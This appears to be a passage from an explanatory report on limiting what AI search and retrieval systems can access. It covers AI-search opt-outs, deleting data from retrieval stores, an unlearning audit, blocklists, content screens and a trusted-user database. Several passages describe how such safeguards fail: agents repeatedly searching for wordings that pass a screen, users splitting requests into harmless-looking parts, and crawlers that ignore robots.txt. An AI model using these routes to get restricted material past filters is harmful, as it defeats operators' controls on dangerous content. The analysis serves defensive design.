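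Regulators have started to treat retrieval separately from training. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority consulted on the controls that Google gives websites over AI features in Search, and by June 2026 it had imposed a binding requirement, according to PPC Land. Google responded with the Search Console switch, which it tested first with UK sites and released worldwide in August. Engadget's *Google will allow websites to exclude themselves from AI search results* reports that sites that opt out get no visits from the AI features, but that Google promises not to lower their ranking in ordinary results. A site owner can therefore refuse quotation in AI Mode and still permit training, which is the opposite of what the newspaper wants. In a statement reprinted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*, Google points to the EU's code of practice for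 general-purpose AI, which recognises robots.txt as a primary way to express preferences about training.

### Deleting a document from a datastore

A company with its own datastore can delete a document itself instead of relying on a crawler to cooperate. But a retrieval system creates many pieces of data from each document, and the company has to find and delete all of them too.

Suppose a hospital's chatbot can search staff files, and a nurse asks the hospital to remove a letter about her sick leave. Deleting the letter from the file store may leave behind:

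- *Chunks*, the short passages into which the system split the letter.
- *Embeddings*, the vectors that represent those passages. They aren't readable text, but they can still match a query.
- *Index entries*, which connect each vector to its passage. Some index software only marks an entry as deleted until the next rebuild.
- *Caches*, which store recent search results and answers to save time. A cached answer can repeat the letter after every passage has gone.
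- *Memories and logs*, such as a summary that the chatbot saved from an earlier conversation about the nurse.
- *Copies*, including backups, synchronised servers and files that another department exported.

*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on removing information from such systems. It describes a system as components connected by arrows, where each arrow means that one component copies another, derives something from it or can influence it. To carry out a removal request, an operator starts at the source and follows the arrows to everything that contains the information, derives from it or could restore it. In the hospital's case, that includes the backup that would restore the letter after a server failure.

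The operator may not control every component. If an outside search provider stores some of the passages, the hospital can ask the provider to delete them, but Xu and colleagues don't accept the provider's confirmation as proof. They consider the obligation still open for any path that nobody could test.

They also set out what a successful test requires:

$$\max_{a,\,h} V_{p,a,h} \le \epsilon_p \ \text{ for every path } p, \quad \min_{h} Q_h \ge \eta, \quad \max_{h} D_h \le \kappa$$

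*V* measures how much influence the removed information still has through path *p*, under access condition *a*, at time *h* after the removal. *Q* measures how well the system still does its other work, and *D* measures how much its behaviour has changed on matters outside the request. The operator chooses the limits *ε*, *η* and *κ* before testing. The maximum and minimum pick out the worst result, so one failure on any path, under any access condition or at any time tested means the whole removal fails. The hospital's removal might pass on the day of deletion and fail a week later, after a synchronised server restores the letter.

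If the hospital had also fine-tuned its model on the staff files, clearing every cache and index would leave the weights as they were.

### What remained after deleting facts from a database

*Limited memory language models* keep facts in a database, much as SILO keeps copyrighted text in a datastore. Their developers train them to look facts up instead of storing them in the weights. Each entry is a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as "Geri Halliwell – famous for – Spice Girls". An operator deletes the entry to stop the model from using the fact.

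Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested this with a model of 382 million parameters. They asked about each fact with the database intact, then after deleting the fact with retrieval on, and then after deleting it with retrieval off. The deletion covered the entry and every equivalent under another name. For a deleted fact *e* with the correct answer *o*, they recorded

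$$L(e) = \mathbb{1}[Y_{\text{off}}(e) = o]$$

$$R(e) = \mathbb{1}[Y_{\text{on}}(e) = o \ \text{and}\ Y_{\text{off}}(e) \neq o]$$

where *Y* is the model's answer with retrieval off or on. *L* equals 1 if the model answers correctly from its weights, and *R* equals 1 if it needs retrieval to do so.

Raeesi and Roed used the database released with the model and also built small databases about countries, politicians and sports in four versions. The average of *L* was 0.11%, or about 13 correct answers in 12,228 evaluations. With retrieval on, the model was still correct in 0.7% to 13.6% of evaluations, depending on the database. The last column is the score after deletion divided by the approximate score before it.

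| Database | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion, retrieval on | After as a share of before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released with the model | 46% | 0.7% | 2% |
| One plain entry per fact | 33% | 3.7% | 11% |
| Facts stored only under other names | 33% | 6.2% | 19% |
| Added entries with the same subject but a different answer | 46% | 7.2% | 16% |
| Added entries that lead to the same answer | 33% | 13.6% | 41% |

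The percentages are shares of evaluations, not of distinct facts. Each evaluation pairs a fact with one of six ways of asking about it, and the totals include facts the model got wrong even before the deletion. The model answered only a third of those questions correctly with the database intact, and 13.6% after the deletion. If the facts it still got right were among those it had known before, about two-fifths of its correct answers survived.

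In one example, Raeesi and Roed deleted the entry giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States. The system then retrieved a remaining paraphrase, which gave Washington as the seat of the United States government, and the model answered correctly. When the nearest remaining entry gave New York as the country's largest city, the model answered New York.

Some of the other correct answers may have been luck. When no entry was similar enough to the query, the system returned the closest one anyway. After everything about a basketball player was deleted, a question about that player's sport could still retrieve another basketball player's entry and produce the right answer. This might explain some of the 3.7% for the plain databases, which had no deliberate paraphrases. Asking about facts that the database never held would show how often this happens.

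Raeesi and Roed also counted correct answers for which the system had retrieved no equivalent of the deleted entry, and this count almost exactly matched *R*. They prove that the two must match if the weights hold no answer and the deletion is complete, so the match mainly confirms that they had deleted every equivalent entry. The residual was highest when more of the remaining entries led to the right answer, which is better evidence for the role of neighbouring entries.

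The low figure for the weights also has limits. The model is tiny and had learned to look facts up, and none of the three conditions included further training to bring out hidden knowledge. The custom databases held only about 100 to 240 facts each. The released database has 54.6 million entries, but Raeesi and Roed leave testing all of it to future work, so the 0.7% figure may not hold at that scale.

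One suggested change to the database is to delete every entry whose vector is close to that of the removed entry. This would remove paraphrases, but probably also legitimate facts about the same subject. Alternatively, the database could store each fact once and make its other names point to that record, so that one deletion removes them all.

### Blocked sites

A company that runs a search agent can restrict what reaches the model even when a site owner is willing to share it. The simplest way is to have the search tool drop every result from a list of blocked domains, as Han and colleagues did with results from Hugging Face.

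Blocking Hugging Face also cuts off everything else on the site, including many harmless datasets that an agent helping programmers could otherwise use. The agent can still open copies of the targeted data on sites that aren't on the blocklist.

An operator can instead allow only approved sites. This blocks unknown copies on other sites, but it also blocks most of the web. The model can still retrieve the document if an approved site holds it, as happened when Wang and colleagues tested Valyu on PubMedQA.

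### Screening pages and answers

A screening program reads each retrieved page and withholds it from the model if it covers a restricted subject. Because the program checks the page's content, it can catch a copy at an unfamiliar address. For this screening, an operator could reuse the filter that cleaned the training data.

A filter that works well for training may be too blunt for this job. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list flagged 8.42% of documents, many of them harmless. If retrieved pages resembled that collection and the list flagged them independently, an agent that opened ten pages would lose at least one nearly 60% of the time:

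$$1 - (1 - 0.0842)^{10} \approx 0.585$$

Wrongly filtering out one harmless document hardly matters when a training set has hundreds of millions, but in a search that document may be the only one that answers the user's question. Adding a classifier would reduce these errors, though it would slow the search and might let more restricted pages through.

Rare misses also matter more when an agent searches repeatedly. If a screen catches 98% of restricted pages and its errors are independent, an agent that finds ten such pages has an 18% chance of getting at least one past the screen. The true chance might be lower, because pages on the same subject resemble each other, or higher, because an agent can keep looking for wordings that pass.

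Screening the answer can stop restricted material whether the model read it on a page or recalled it from its weights, so it also covers what the training filter missed. However, an answer that helps a vaccine researcher may be identical to one that helps an attacker, and the screen can't distinguish them without information about who is asking. Users can also split a request into parts that each look harmless, as Shumailov and colleagues warned. If the agent can write files or send messages, the operator has to screen those too.

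### A database for trusted users

O'Brien and colleagues propose that a developer train a model without the sensitive material, keep that material in a separate database, and connect the database only for trusted users. A vetted virologist could then ask about a restricted paper and get an answer based on it, while anyone else asking the same question would be using a model that can neither recall the paper nor retrieve it.

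The proposal works only because a filtered model can use retrieved information that it didn't learn in training, so adding circuit breaking would probably defeat it. Trusted users may also get less help with demanding research if the model lacks the background to follow the papers.

The software that runs the database has to check permissions before it returns any text. An instruction telling the model to keep a document secret is much weaker, because the document is already in the context. Caches and memories need the same check. Otherwise, the system might save an answer it gave the virologist and later give it to someone else who asks a similar question.

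Ordinary users lose only the restricted material, so the controls mainly burden legitimate researchers who can't easily prove who they are, such as students or scientists without a well-known employer. The developer also has to vet people and watch for shared accounts. If the same papers are available on the open web, restricting the database offers little protection unless the developer also restricts the model's web search.

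### Open-weight models with their own search tools

An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download. The download doesn't include the controls above, which are software and agreements separate from the weights. Whoever runs the model chooses the search tool and decides whether to block sites or screen text.

That person can also write a crawler that ignores robots.txt and identifies itself as an ordinary browser. A network-level block may catch it, but only if the blocking company recognises the traffic. Deleting a document from a company's datastore doesn't affect a copy they have already saved. They can't open the trusted users' database without an account, but they can build their own from its public papers.

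Some of the limits return when a customer rents a search service. Microsoft's contract for its service lets customers use retrieved text temporarily for a single query but not train a model on it. From February 2027, site owners will be able to exclude their pages from this service. These limits would also apply to customers using open-weight models, though these customers could switch to another service or build their own index.

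A login or paywall at the source works no matter which model a person uses, as long as nobody with access has copied the document elsewhere. It also keeps out people without an account who only want to read the page themselves.
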